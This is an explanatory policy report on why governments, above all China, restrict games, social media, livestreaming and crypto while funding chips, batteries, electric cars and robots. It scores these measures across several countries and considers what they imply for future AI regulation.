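# Why governments treat persuasive digital technologies differently from industrial ones

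## What is being compared, and what counts as different treatment

Many governments limit social media, video games, livestreaming and cryptocurrency, and many of the same governments pay companies to make computer chips, batteries, vehicles and robots. China is the best-known case. The pattern matters for artificial intelligence because AI can both keep a lonely teenager talking late into the night and run a production line. Understanding how governments treated the earlier technologies, and why, may help predict which AI capabilities they will suppress and which they will pay for.

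Both halves of the Chinese pattern, restricting persuasive technologies and backing industrial ones, appeared in one week of 2021. On Monday 30 August, the National Press and Publication Administration, which oversees games, told online game companies to serve minors only between 8 and 9 pm on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and official holidays, according to Xinhua's *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021). That Friday, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), disclosed plans for an $8.87 billion factory in Shanghai. An investment entity chosen by the city government would take 25% of the venture (Ding, *Chipmaker SMIC Inks Deal With Shanghai for $8.8 Billion Factory*, 2021).

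Axios' *China's homegrown techlash* traces the campaign against internet companies back to November 2020, when the government blocked the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Financial. The government fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion the following April, and then barred the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores. The campaign spared hardware makers. Noahpinion's *Why is China smashing its tech industry?* pointed out at the time that the telecoms-equipment company Huawei still seemed to have the state's full backing, and public money was pouring into even speculative chip startups. In Marketplace's *Why is China targeting its own internet companies?* (2021), Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal said the division was between technology that is nice to have and technology that China's leaders think they need.

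That description is a fair start but too loose to test. It doesn't clearly place companies like Alibaba, which sells many physical goods, or Didi, which moves people around in cars. We need to know which technologies belong in each group and what counts as different treatment before we can ask why governments treat the two groups differently.

### Persuasive and industrial technology

Here, a persuasive digital technology is a digital service that works mainly by holding attention or by changing what people believe, feel or buy. Examples include social media, video games and livestreams. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) uses an older, wider definition, in which a computer is persuasive if the people who make, distribute or adopt it intend it to change someone's attitudes or behaviour. That includes a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when a jogger eases off, and an electronic organiser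 that a mother gives her son in the hope that he will become more organised. This definition is too broad for this report because it would class much of what electronics factories make as persuasive. The narrower definition depends on what a service mainly does, not on what anyone intended, so it includes a feed that shifts its users' politics by accident.

Industrial technology means technology for making physical goods, and the goods themselves: chips, batteries, vehicles, telecoms equipment and robots. This is close to how statisticians define manufacturing. The UN Statistics Division's *ISIC, Rev. 4*, an international classification of economic activities, defines manufacturing mainly as the physical or chemical transformation of materials into new products, but warns that this cannot be the only criterion.

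Some technologies are hard to classify. Cryptocurrency counts here as a borderline persuasive technology because its price depends heavily on what other people believe it is worth and it spreads through networks of users, although it does not hold attention the way a game does. Phones and connected cars are factory products, but most people reach their feeds through a phone, and a connected car has cameras, an internet link and a screen full of apps.

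A workable rule for phones and cars is to classify each measure by the part of the product it affects. A subsidy for a phone assembly plant concerns industrial technology, while a time limit on an app concerns persuasive technology, even though both involve the same phone. Fogg makes the related point that persuasiveness does not reside in the device. The rule works less well for e-commerce. An online marketplace changes what people buy, which makes it persuasive, but it also gives factories a way to reach their customers. E-commerce is best left as an awkward case, which will be useful later because the explanations differ on such cases.

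### Risk and control

Two properties of a technology might explain how officials treat it, and people run them together constantly.

Risk magnitude is expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A one-in-ten chance of injuring 100 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring 10,000 both come to ten expected injuries. The European Union's AI Act also defines risk in terms of probability and severity, though the European Commission's *Article 3* refers only to combining them, not multiplying them. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains in *Risk levels* that the Act's principle is stricter regulation for higher risk, and lists computer games that use AI among the applications that need few rules or none. Chinese officials, by contrast, imposed a curfew on minors playing online games. The two governments may disagree about how much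 harm games do, they may have different harms in mind, or at least one of them may be weighing something besides harm.

Perceived controllability is how far officials believe they can see what a technology is doing, identify who is responsible, stop it and undo its effects. The term refers to perception because officials act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. A government can have some of these four abilities without the others.

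The ability to see and the ability to attribute come close to what the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called "regulability". In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he observed that the internet's basic protocols pass data along without recording what it is or which person sent it, so governments have trouble regulating content or holding anyone responsible. Lessig also insisted that engineers can change this by adding a layer that identifies users, which makes the same network easy to govern. In China, for example, every online game must connect to a state system that checks players' real names, according to the consultancy AppInChina's translation of the 2021 notice. Controllability therefore depends partly on what a state builds, and a technology that looks ungovernable in one decade may not look so in the next.

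A government that can see a technology may still be unable to stop it. An online game stops when its company switches off the servers, but a single-player game that someone has already installed keeps working. Xiao (2021), in *People's Republic of China Legal Update*, suggests that the notice may have left offline games alone because enforcement would be difficult. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates a dilemma named after the scholar David Collingridge: early on, governments know too little about a technology's effects to manage it well, and by the time they know enough, the people who depend on it make it hard to control. A ministry may therefore still have the legal power to stop a technology long after it has become unable to do so in practice.

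Reversing the effects is usually the hardest of the four. A carmaker can recall a model and replace its faulty brakes, but nobody can withdraw a rumour once it has spread or give a student back a year spent on a game.

Risk and controllability affect each other, since harm that nobody can stop lasts longer and adds up to more, but they vary independently often enough to compare. Cars kill a great many people, yet they can be controlled because each has a number plate, a registered owner and a manufacturer with an address. In everyday judgement, people combine the two. Kasperson et al. (1988) describe the technical concept of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude, and report that most people use a broader concept, which includes whether the exposure is voluntary and whether they can personally influence the outcome. So a politician who calls a technology "risky" may already be making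 a judgement about control.

### Whose control

The other source of confusion is that people who complain about lost control rarely specify who has lost it. The candidates include the home state, the user, and a foreign government. The same four abilities apply to each.

| Ability | The home state | The user | A foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Can officials find out what the technology is doing, and to whom? | Can users tell how long they have spent on it? | Can it collect data about another country's people? |
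| Attribute | Can officials name the person or company behind an act? | Can users tell their own wishes from the pull of the design? | Can it tie the data to particular individuals? |
| Stop | Can officials halt it soon enough to matter? | Can users put it down? | Can it make a supplier withhold content, updates or parts? |
| Reverse | Can officials repair the damage? | Can users recover the lost sleep or money? | Can it decide whether the supply resumes? |

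Officials worry when the answers are yes for a foreign government, and usually when they are no for the home state or the user. Both worries are called "losing control".

American and European authorities have objected to TikTok, the short-video app, for different reasons: the Americans over Chinese control, the Europeans over harm to users. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) upheld a law that barred American companies from distributing or maintaining the app unless its US operation broke free of Chinese control. The justices relied on the risk that TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, might have to share the sensitive data of 170 million American users with Beijing. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objects to features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because they may lead to compulsive behaviour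 and weaken users' self-control. In November 2026 the Commission also accused TikTok of letting its "For You" feed draw users into "rabbit holes" of content about sadness, self-harm and body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reported that officials believed this to be the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere. Neither of the Commission's findings is final.

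The American and European complaints have little in common, since selling TikTok to an American owner would not address infinite scroll, and redesigning the feed would leave ByteDance in charge of the data. *Axios* attributes a further concern to China's leaders, that a large social platform could weaken the ruling party's control over information at home during a crisis. Neither a sale nor a redesign would necessarily resolve that concern.

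People confuse these because a single measure often changes several of them at once. The real-name check on Chinese gamers gives the state more power to see and attribute activity, while the notice's stated purpose is to prevent addiction in minors. Anyone who reads it as proof that China restricts what it cannot control has to explain who lacked control. The state hardly did, at least not in any simple way, since a government that can limit the country's teenagers to three hours of online play a week has a good deal of control over games, even though, as Xiao notes, some children borrow or buy adults' accounts. From here on, "control" alone means control by the home state. This report treats compulsive use as a form of harm and specifies when it means control by a foreign government.

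### Scoring restriction and promotion

Different treatment here means a difference in restriction or promotion. A restriction is a state measure that limits who may offer or use a technology, for how long, or for what purpose. Promotion is a state measure that lowers the cost of a technology or raises its use. Each gets a score from 0 to 4.

| Score | Restriction | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
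| 1 | Disclosure or safety standards | Official targets or endorsement |
| 2 | Age or time limits | Tax relief or cheap credit |
| 3 | Permission needed to operate | Subsidies or state purchases |
| 4 | Ban | Large, sustained state investment, with the state as part-owner |

The two scores are separate because a state can subsidise and regulate the same industry, and often does. Most countries, for example, require a licence to drive a car and forbid children to drive, which gives cars a restriction score of 3, and several of those countries also pay people to buy electric models. A single scale from "hostile" to "friendly" would put cars somewhere in the middle and hide the fact that some governments both restrict and support them.

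Other ways of classifying rules serve other purposes. Digital Policy Alert's *Limitation of online video gaming time to three hours per week*, an entry in a database of technology rules, classifies the Chinese curfew as an age verification requirement under consumer protection, which identifies the legal tool but not how strict it is. The AI Act's levels are based on how risky an application is. Risk is one possible explanation for different treatment, so using those levels here would build that explanation into the measurement.

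Each score reflects the strongest measure in force that is specific to the technology. Building permits do not count, because they would give every workshop as high a score as a casino. The scores only rank measures, so a 4 is not twice a 2. They are also coarse and can miss large changes. The 2021 notice cut the time Chinese minors could play in a normal week from 13.5 hours, by Xiao's count, to three, but the time limit scores 2 both before and after.

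China's video games and chips, as they stood in late 2021, show how the scoring works. The time limit on minors' gaming scores 2 for restriction, but a company also needs government approval to publish a game in China for players of any age, which raises the score to 3. Promotion of games was low and scores 1, because Shanghai had set an official target of becoming a world capital of e-sports. One could argue for 2, because game studios can count as software companies, which receive tax relief from the central government.

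Chip plants had to meet pollution and workplace-safety standards, which gives them a restriction score of 1. For promotion, gov.cn's *China stresses high-quality development in integrated circuits and software* (2020) describes a ten-year exemption from corporate income tax for qualifying producers of chips at 28 nanometres or finer, which alone would score 2. The state also took ownership stakes. Besides Shanghai's quarter share of the new SMIC plant, a national chip fund agreed in November 2021 to take 22% of the company's Shenzhen subsidiary for about $531 million, according to Global Times' *China's state-owned integrated circuit fund to invest in the Shenzhen subsidiary* (2021). The next national fund, with the Ministry of Finance as its largest holder, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), according to Fortune (2024). That was nearly as much as the two earlier rounds combined. Together,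 these measures give chips a promotion score of 4.

So games score 3 for restriction and 1 for promotion, while chips score 1 for restriction and 4 for promotion. This is the clearest form of "different treatment", in which one technology scores higher on restriction and the other scores higher on promotion.

### Four explanations

Four views compete to explain such gaps.

- The control view is that states restrict technologies they believe they cannot control.
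- The harm view is that states restrict technologies that injure people, above all children.
- The production view is that states back technologies that add to national production and power, and tolerate or limit the rest.
- The institutions view is that constitutions, lobbies, public opinion and the state of the economy decide what governments restrict, and when.

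## China's limits on games, livestreams and crypto, and its support for hardware

Chinese regulators gave a different reason for each of the three moves that opened their campaign against internet companies. The Shanghai Stock Exchange halted Ant's share sale on 3 November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, and said changes to online finance rules might leave the company unfit to list. The market regulator fined Alibaba under competition law for stopping merchants from also selling on rival sites. In July 2021, two days after Didi listed in New York, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, opened a security review of the company and soon accused it of collecting personal data illegally.

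Governments elsewhere regulate large companies on the same three grounds, which have little to do with persuasion. China's rules on games, livestreams and cryptocurrency are better evidence, because each covers a whole kind of technology and officials publicly explained each one.

### How the gaming limit works

The 2021 curfew replaced a looser 2019 limit, which had allowed minors an hour and a half of online play on weekdays and three hours on weekends and holidays. In an interview carried by Zhengzhou Daily (2021), an official of the National Press and Publication Administration said many parents had complained that the old limit was too generous and that gaming was damaging their children's studies and health. The official added that online games are unusually immersive and that minors have weak self-control. In Xinhua's account, an agency official accepted that some online games, such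 as chess, can help children develop, and left families to decide how long children spend on suitable offline games.

Enforcing the curfew takes five steps, and companies do most of the work.

1. The company gets a licence for the game. The agency grants one only if the game has a built-in mechanism against addiction, according to Harris Sliwoski's *China Online Game Addiction Prevention Requirements*, a law firm's guide.
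2. The company connects the game to the state's identity system. It uploads the licence and a picture of the screen where players register, and officials review the application. The procedure comes from the Central Propaganda Department information centre's *Operating Manual for the Online Game Real-Name System* (2021).
3. The player enters a name and an 18-digit identity number, which the company sends to the system. The system replies that the check has passed, has failed or is still pending. Each player who passes gets a 38-character code, and the first six characters encode a date of birth, as the information centre's *Technical Specification for Connecting to the Real-Name System* (2021) sets out. A person has the same code in every company's games.
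4. The company reports when each player logs on and off, normally within three minutes. It has to report adults as well as children.
5. The company's own software turns minors away outside the permitted hour and cuts them off when the hour ends.

The state's system lets officials see who is playing and when, but it does not end anyone's session. *User Manual for the Online Game Real-Name System*, a set of answers for game companies, tells them to enforce the time limits on their own platforms. Officials therefore rely on the companies to stop children from playing past the limits, and on the threat of punishment to make the companies do it.

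This division of work made the old limit hard to apply. The same answers told companies to add up a player's time across all the games on one platform, and promised that the total would later cover every platform. Until then, a teenager who had used up the day's allowance with one company could start again with another. The stricter August 2021 notice removed the need for a total, because a company can enforce a fixed hour knowing only a player's birth date and the time. The official gave parents' complaints, not ease of enforcement, as the reason for the change.

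The weak point is the identity check, which confirms that a name and number belong to a real person but not that this person is holding the phone. Children can therefore get in with an adult's details, as the official interviewed in Zhengzhou Daily conceded. Tencent, China's largest games company, had already responded by adding face scans to more than 60 games, according to *Tencent's latest strategy to stop kids playing games late at night* (Greig, 2021). Between 10 pm and 8 am, Tencent treated anyone who refused or failed a scan as a minor and logged them off. The notice does not require face scans, as Xiao points out. It did end a guest mode that had let people try a game for up to an hour without proving who they were.

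The system's designers also chose to let people play before their identity is confirmed. A check may take up to 48 hours, and the player can log on and spend money in the meantime. If the system breaks down, everyone can keep playing. For purely single-player computer games, the online store handles the identity check at the time of sale.

Inspections put pressure on game companies to comply. In 2020 the agency checked more than 10,000 games and took action against more than 50 companies. China Daily (2021) reported in *Officials Summon Tencent, NetEase and Other Game Companies and Platforms* that on 8 September 2021, officials from four authorities summoned Tencent, its rival NetEase and other companies to a meeting about the new curfew, which had taken effect a week earlier.

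A small case from Xiamen illustrates routine enforcement. At half past ten on a Tuesday night in April 2023, inspectors remotely examined a local company's gaming app and found that a minor's account could still play three games and pay for extras. The company had built an anti-addiction system but had not really used it. The inspectors fined it 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and its legal representative another 10,000, according to the Xiamen cultural market enforcement team's *Case of a Xiamen Company Providing Online Games to Minors at Night*. Those are the lowest fines the law allows for a company that made little or no money from the offence. A company that made over a million yuan from it can be fined up to ten times that income, and in serious cases officials can close the business.

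The inspectors relied on the Law on the Protection of Minors, which bans games for minors between 10 pm and 8 am, although the 2021 notice already banned minors from playing at any time on a Tuesday.

This kind of control depends on a national identity register that companies can query in a fraction of a second, and on officials being able to refuse licences and fine companies. Officials have much less power over games on foreign servers, which Xiao lists among the loopholes that the notice left open.

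### Livestreams

Livestream hosts earn money from virtual gifts, which viewers buy and send during a broadcast. On 7 May 2022 four state and Party bodies, including the culture ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, told platforms to stop selling these gifts to minors, according to China Daily's *Minors barred from buying gifts for livestreamers* (2022). Platforms also had to stop serving minors after 10 pm and bar children under 16 from hosting. Hosts aged 16 or 17 need a guardian's consent.

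An official said some platforms had neglected their responsibilities, and that children were seriously harming their physical and mental health by watching too much livestreaming and buying gifts. The official also described livestreaming as a new cultural industry, and the document's stated aims include the industry's orderly development.

Most of the rules concern children, but one also affects adults. According to SHINE, a Shanghai news site, platforms must limit how often two hosts compete against each other live between 8 and 10 pm. Adults and children both watch these contests, known as "PK". SHINE nevertheless expected that the rules would not harm the booming industry.

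Unlike the gaming curfew, the livestream rules can also undo some of the damage. If a child has used an adult's account to buy gifts, the platform must investigate and return the money.

In August 2023 regulators proposed a "minor mode" that would restrict a child's whole phone overnight, rather than just individual apps. Fortune (2023) reported that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, already had a teenager mode that blocked videos of pranks and superstitions.

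### Cryptocurrency

Officials went furthest on cryptocurrency, banning both trading and mining, in which computers perform huge numbers of calculations to earn new coins. They banned the two for different reasons and published a separate notice on each on 24 September 2021.

The central bank and nine other bodies issued the trading notice. It made all business involving virtual currencies illegal, including services that foreign exchanges offer to Chinese residents online, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation on virtual currency trading, speculation* (2021). The official English text, the People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, says speculation has disrupted the economy and encouraged gambling, fraud, pyramid schemes and money laundering. It also cites national security and social stability.

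In their notice on cryptocurrency mining, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and ten other bodies prohibited new mining projects and made the ban one of the criteria for judging whether local governments were saving energy. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that they objected to mining because it uses a lot of energy, emits a lot of carbon and contributes little to the economy. They also objected that it does little for industrial development or scientific progress, according to China Justice Observer, a legal news site. They did not mention addiction or children. Mining does not involve persuading anyone, and the agencies compared its electricity use with what it produced.

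On 6 February 2026 the central bank and seven other departments, with the State Council's approval, replaced the trading notice, which had singled out foreign exchanges, with a broader one. *Virtual Currency Business Faces a New Round of Sweeping Crackdowns* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) explains that the new notice forbids any foreign company or individual to provide crypto services to people in China without authorisation. Issuing a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed value) abroad that is tied to the Chinese currency requires approval, and similar limits now cover tokens that represent ordinary assets. Xinhua's *China tightens regulation of virtual currencies, real-world asset tokenization* (2026) reports that the departments said speculation had recently disrupted the financial order again and endangered people's property.

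These bans give crypto a restriction score of 4, the highest of any technology covered so far. They mainly target businesses, but a court can also declare an ordinary investor's crypto investment void if it offends "public order and good customs", a phrase that Xie and colleagues say leaves judges a lot of discretion.

### Money for hardware

In October 2021 China's planning agency said it would add crypto mining to the industries marked for elimination in its national industrial guidance, Global Times reported. The same guidance also lists industries to encourage, including chips, robots and electric vehicle parts.

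The best-known statement of those priorities is Made in China 2025, a plan the State Council published in May 2015. It listed ten sectors for support, including information technology, robots and electric vehicles, and set a target for China to supply 70% of its own core components and basic materials by 2025. The stated reason was that national strength depends on manufacturing. Officials largely stopped using the name after 2018, when it had become a grievance in the trade war with the United States, but the spending continued under other names.

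| Support | When | Size |
|---|---|---|
| First national chip fund | 2014 | 139 billion yuan |
| Second national chip fund | 2019 | 204 billion yuan |
| Third national chip fund | 2024 | 344 billion yuan |
| Purchase-tax relief for electric and other "new energy" vehicles | 2024–27 | 520 billion yuan (official estimate) |
| Trade-in subsidies for cars, appliances and electronics | 2025 | 300 billion yuan |
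| State-led venture fund for robotics, AI and other new technology | Announced 2025 | About 1 trillion yuan over 20 years |

Adding these amounts together would be a mistake. The chip funds buy stakes in companies and may get their money back, whereas tax relief is money the state never collects. The trade-in subsidies pay for refrigerators as well as cars. The planning agency expects local governments and private investors to supply much of the venture fund's money.

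China has helped people buy electric cars for well over a decade. The central government subsidised purchases until the end of 2022 and has given relief from the 10% purchase tax since 2014. In 2025 buyers paid no purchase tax on most models, saving up to 30,000 yuan per car. In 2026 the government halved the relief and cut the maximum saving to 15,000 yuan. Buyers who scrap an old car for an electric one can still claim up to 20,000 yuan more under the trade-in scheme.

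Since January 2025 the scheme has also covered phones, including those on which children play the games the government limits. The subsidy is 15% of the price, up to 500 yuan.

Robots are the newer priority. In March 2025 the premier's annual report to the legislature named "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines, among the industries the state would foster. By November the planning agency was warning of a bubble, with more than 150 companies making humanoid robots and many of them producing very similar models.

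Electric cars have also faced limits, and since January 2026 their makers have needed a licence to export them. On a strict reading, this raises the cars' restriction score, though an export licence has little in common with a limit on when teenagers can play games. In both cases, officials were trying to manage an industry that their own support had helped to overcrowd, so neither measure is evidence that Beijing has turned against hardware.

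### Easing after 2022, and a rule that regulators dropped

Pressure on internet companies eased after 2021. The press administration approved no new games between late July 2021 and April 2022, but it approved about 500 in 2022 and about 1,400 in 2024. Didi returned to the app stores in January 2023. The curfew for minors stayed in place, and in December 2025 an industry report estimated that 71% of minors played games for less than three hours a week, according to Banyuetan's *Game Anti-Addiction Work Enters Its "Family" Stage* (2025).

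The government retreated most clearly on adults' spending. On 22 December 2023, the press administration published draft rules, *Measures for the Administration of Online Games (Draft for Comment)* (2023), and invited comments for a month. The industry had lacked a general regulation since 2019, when the government repealed the culture ministry's rules after moving responsibility for games to the press administration. Xu, He and colleagues (2023) explain in the legal commentary *All Streams Return to the Sea, a New Chapter Takes Shape* that the draft's 64 articles would have filled this gap by collecting scattered rules and adding new ones. For example, companies that operate games would have needed the same kind of publishing licence as companies that publish them.

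The new rules on money attracted most of the attention. Every game would have had to cap how much players of any age could put into their accounts. The draft would also have banned rewards for logging on every day and for a player's first payment, which games use to bring people back and get them to spend. The stated purposes included protecting players' rights and children's health, as well as the healthy development of the industry.

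Tencent's shares fell by about 12% and NetEase's by about 25% on the day the draft was released. The next day the press administration promised to study the objections and improve the text, and on the following Monday it approved 105 new games. In January the draft disappeared from the agency's website without explanation. The order of events strongly suggests that the fall in share prices influenced the agency, although it never said so.

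Players under 16 brought in only 2.6% of Tencent's game receipts in China in the second quarter of 2021, according to company figures that Xiao cites, so the curfew had cost the company little. A cap on spending by players of all ages threatened the other 97.4%. Children's spending remained limited under a State Council regulation that took effect on 1 January 2024, ten days after the draft appeared. It requires online services to limit how much minors of different ages can spend.

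## How other governments treat the same technologies

India, South Korea, Vietnam, Australia, the European Union and the United States all spend public money on hardware, as China does. They differ much more in how they treat social media, games, livestreaming and crypto. Three of the six help fund game development.

The table shows their scores on the scales used for China, as of December 2026. The first number in each cell is restriction and the second is promotion.

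| Technology | India | South Korea | Vietnam | Australia | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 1† / 1 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1† / 0 |
| Games | 4‡ / 1 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Livestreaming | 1† / 1 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Crypto | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| Hardware | 1† / 3 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 1† / 3 | 1 / 3 | 1† / 4 |

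† The government also shuts out particular foreign-controlled suppliers. ‡ Games played for money only.

Some of these scores depend on judgement calls. A ban on one foreign company's app gets a dagger instead of a 4, because other companies can still offer the same kind of service. Age ratings for games count as age limits. The scores leave out laws that do not apply yet and the laws of individual American states and EU members. Grants count as the same kind of promotion whether they go to a small game studio or a giant chip plant, which is why the EU gets a 3 for both games and hardware.

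### India

On 29 June 2020, two weeks after 20 Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops, India blocked 59 Chinese apps. They included TikTok, which had about 200 million users in India, and the livestreaming app Bigo Live. The government used a section of the Information Technology Act that lets it block online services to protect national security and public order. It made the ban permanent in January 2021.

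Chinese brands continued to sell most of India's smartphones. The Indian government had just begun paying manufacturers, including foreign ones, a bonus of 4 to 6% on their additional sales of phones made in the country. It was stricter about telecoms networks, where since 2021 operators have had to buy new equipment from suppliers the government trusts.

Social media companies from other countries face lighter rules. India requires large platforms to appoint compliance officers and publish monthly reports on complaints. It has no national age limit, though several states were considering restrictions for children in July 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. The government also supports the industry, and in 2025 it announced a $1 billion fund for online creators.

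India is much harder on games played for money. Parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act in two days in August 2025, and the president signed it on 22 August. It bans any online game in which players stake money in the hope of winning more, whether the game depends on skill or luck. Anyone who offers one faces up to three years in prison. The government said about 450 million Indians were losing a total of 200 billion rupees (about $2.3 billion) a year, and cited addiction, suicides and money laundering. Large companies such as Dream11, which ran paid fantasy-cricket contests, stopped taking money within days. Gaming companies challenged the law, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court took over their cases.

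The same act promotes e-sports and casual games without stakes, so one statute accounts for both of India's scores for games.

India taxes crypto heavily but has not banned it. Since April 2022, traders have had to pay 30% of every gain, with no deduction for losses. Someone who makes 100,000 rupees on one coin and loses 100,000 on another owes 30,000 rupees in tax despite making no overall profit. Since July 2022, buyers have also had to withhold 1% of the value of most trades for the tax authorities. The restriction score excludes these measures because a tax does not limit who may use a technology. India scores 3 because exchanges must register with the government's financial intelligence unit.

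India's government set aside 760 billion rupees (about $10 billion at the time) for chips in December 2021. It pays half the cost of an approved plant, and state governments add more. The largest project is a factory that Tata, an Indian conglomerate, is building in Gujarat with Taiwan's Powerchip.

### South Korea

South Korea tried a gaming curfew a decade before China's strictest one. From November 2011, online game companies had to shut out players under 16 between midnight and 6 am. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2014. The law mainly affected computer games, and teenagers moved to phones, which it did not cover.

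The curfew also led to an embarrassing age restriction on *Minecraft*, a building game popular with children. When Microsoft moved players to a new account system in 2021, it let only adults register in Korea instead of building a separate curfew for children there.

The government announced the end of the curfew on 25 August 2021, five days before China tightened its own. It said it wanted to respect young people's rights and leave the matter to families. The repeal took effect on 1 January 2022. Parents or players under 18 can still ask a company to block play at hours they choose.

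South Korea now has only age ratings and the optional block, so its restriction score is 2. The state also gives grants to game developers through its content agency, so games count as one of its promoted industries. For ten years, one ministry paid companies to make games while another kept children from playing them at night.

Social media companies have had fewer limits. Large platforms must filter out illegally filmed sexual material and report on what they remove. South Korea was among the countries considering or preparing age restrictions in June 2026, according to ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026).

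South Korea gave crypto exchanges until 24 September 2021 to register with the authorities, and those trading in won also needed a bank that would check their customers' names. China published its notices against crypto trading and mining on the same day. A South Korean law in force since July 2024 also requires exchanges to keep customers' money in banks and most of their coins offline, where hackers cannot easily reach them.

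In 2025 South Korea's National Assembly raised the tax credit for large companies investing in chip plants from 15% to 20% of what they spend, and from 25% to 30% for smaller ones. A special act passed in January 2026 also gives the government a legal basis for subsidizing chip companies directly.

### Vietnam

Vietnam comes closest to China. Decree 147, in force since 25 December 2024, covers social media, livestreams and games together.

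Vietnam requires social media users to verify their accounts with a Vietnamese phone number or, if they don't have one, an identity number. Only verified users may post, comment or livestream. A parent or guardian must register the account of anyone under 16 and supervise the child's use of it. Domestic social networks above a certain size need a licence, and large foreign ones must notify the ministry and remove illegal content within 24 hours of a request.

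The decree limits players under 18 to 60 minutes a day on any one game and 180 minutes a day across all of a company's games. As with China's 2019 daily limit, teenagers can get round this by switching companies. Companies also need a licence and approval for online games with many players. Officials still want the industry to grow, and have talked of a billion dollars in annual revenue.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Digital Technology Industry on 14 June 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and offers tax and land incentives to companies that make chips, AI systems and other digital products. A separate fund can repay up to half of the initial investment in a research centre for chips or AI. The country's chip strategy calls for at least 100 design companies, one small factory and ten packaging and testing plants by 2030.

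The same law gives crypto assets legal recognition for the first time, after years in which their legal status was unclear. In September 2025 the government began a five-year trial of licensed exchanges, creating a small market that it can supervise closely. Each exchange needs at least 10 trillion dong (about $380 million) in capital, and foreigners may own no more than 49% of it. Starting six months after the first exchange is licensed, Vietnamese investors who trade elsewhere can face penalties.

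### Australia

Australia's law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media passed in November 2024 and took effect on 10 December 2025. It holds platforms responsible and does not penalize children or their parents. ABC News lists ten covered services: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, X, Reddit, YouTube, and the livestreaming sites Twitch and Kick. Companies that do not take reasonable steps to remove younger users' accounts could be fined up to A$49.5 million ($35 million). In September, GMJ News' *Australia Tightens Social Media Enforcement With $99 Million Penalties* (2026) reported that the government was doubling the maximum fine.

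Australia's social media ban for under-16s remains in force. Meta has removed 1,536,000 Australian Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), although regulators say many teenagers still use social media.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s exempts services whose main purpose is gaming, so children there can keep their accounts on Roblox, a platform where users make and play games together. Indonesia put Roblox on its list of services closed to under-16s. Australia relies instead on age ratings for games, and since September 2024 it has restricted new games with simulated gambling to adults. While restricting social media, it also supports game development by refunding 30% of studios' eligible costs through the tax system.

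Crypto exchanges must register with the financial-crime agency, and a bill introduced in November 2025 extends financial-services licensing to crypto platforms.

Australian support for hardware goes mainly to energy. Since July 2025 the federal government has taken about 30% off the price of a home battery, and it subsidises the manufacture of batteries and solar panels. It also joined Queensland in a A$940 million package of loans and investment for PsiQuantum, which is building a quantum computer in Brisbane. But it had earlier stopped subsidising carmakers, and the last car factory closed in 2017. In 2018 it barred Huawei from supplying the country's 5G networks.

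### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, sets no minimum age for social media. Article 28 requires platforms open to children to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025, the European Commission added more than 60 pages of guidelines, which suggest steps such as making children's accounts private by default (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

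On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed the much stricter KIDS Act, which would forbid children under 13 to open social media accounts. Children of 13 and 14 could have limited accounts, reached through a parent's account, and full accounts would start at 15.

The proposal covers much more than age. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that it would require the largest platforms to show that their services are safe by design, and would ban infinite scroll, feeds based on profiling, and notifications during sleeping hours. These duties would also cover online games and AI companions (AI services built for sustained emotional interaction with a user). Investigations would have to finish within 90 days, and fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue.

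None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* set a deadline of 26 November 2026 for comments, which will go to the European Parliament and the Council (the member governments). Parliament had already passed a non-binding resolution, reported in *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*, that called for a minimum age of 16 and a ban on loot boxes (random prizes that players buy in games).

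Games currently score 0 for restriction at EU level, although some member states, including Germany, enforce age ratings by law. The EU gives development grants to game studios through its culture programme.

The EU's main crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, lets a company authorised in one member country do business in all 27. Its stablecoin rules have applied since June 2024 and its rules for exchanges and other services since December 2024. Companies already in business had until 1 July 2026 at the latest to get authorisation.

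The EU's Chips Act took effect on 21 September 2023 with a total of €43 billion, but only €3.3 billion of that came directly from the EU budget, according to Techzine's *European Chips Act is now in force*. The act was meant to help double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The share is still below 10%, and the European Parliament's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) says the first law focused too much on huge factories and too little on design, packaging and demand. Intel cancelled the best-known of those factories, a plant in Magdeburg, in 2025, despite an offer of about €10 billion in German subsidies.

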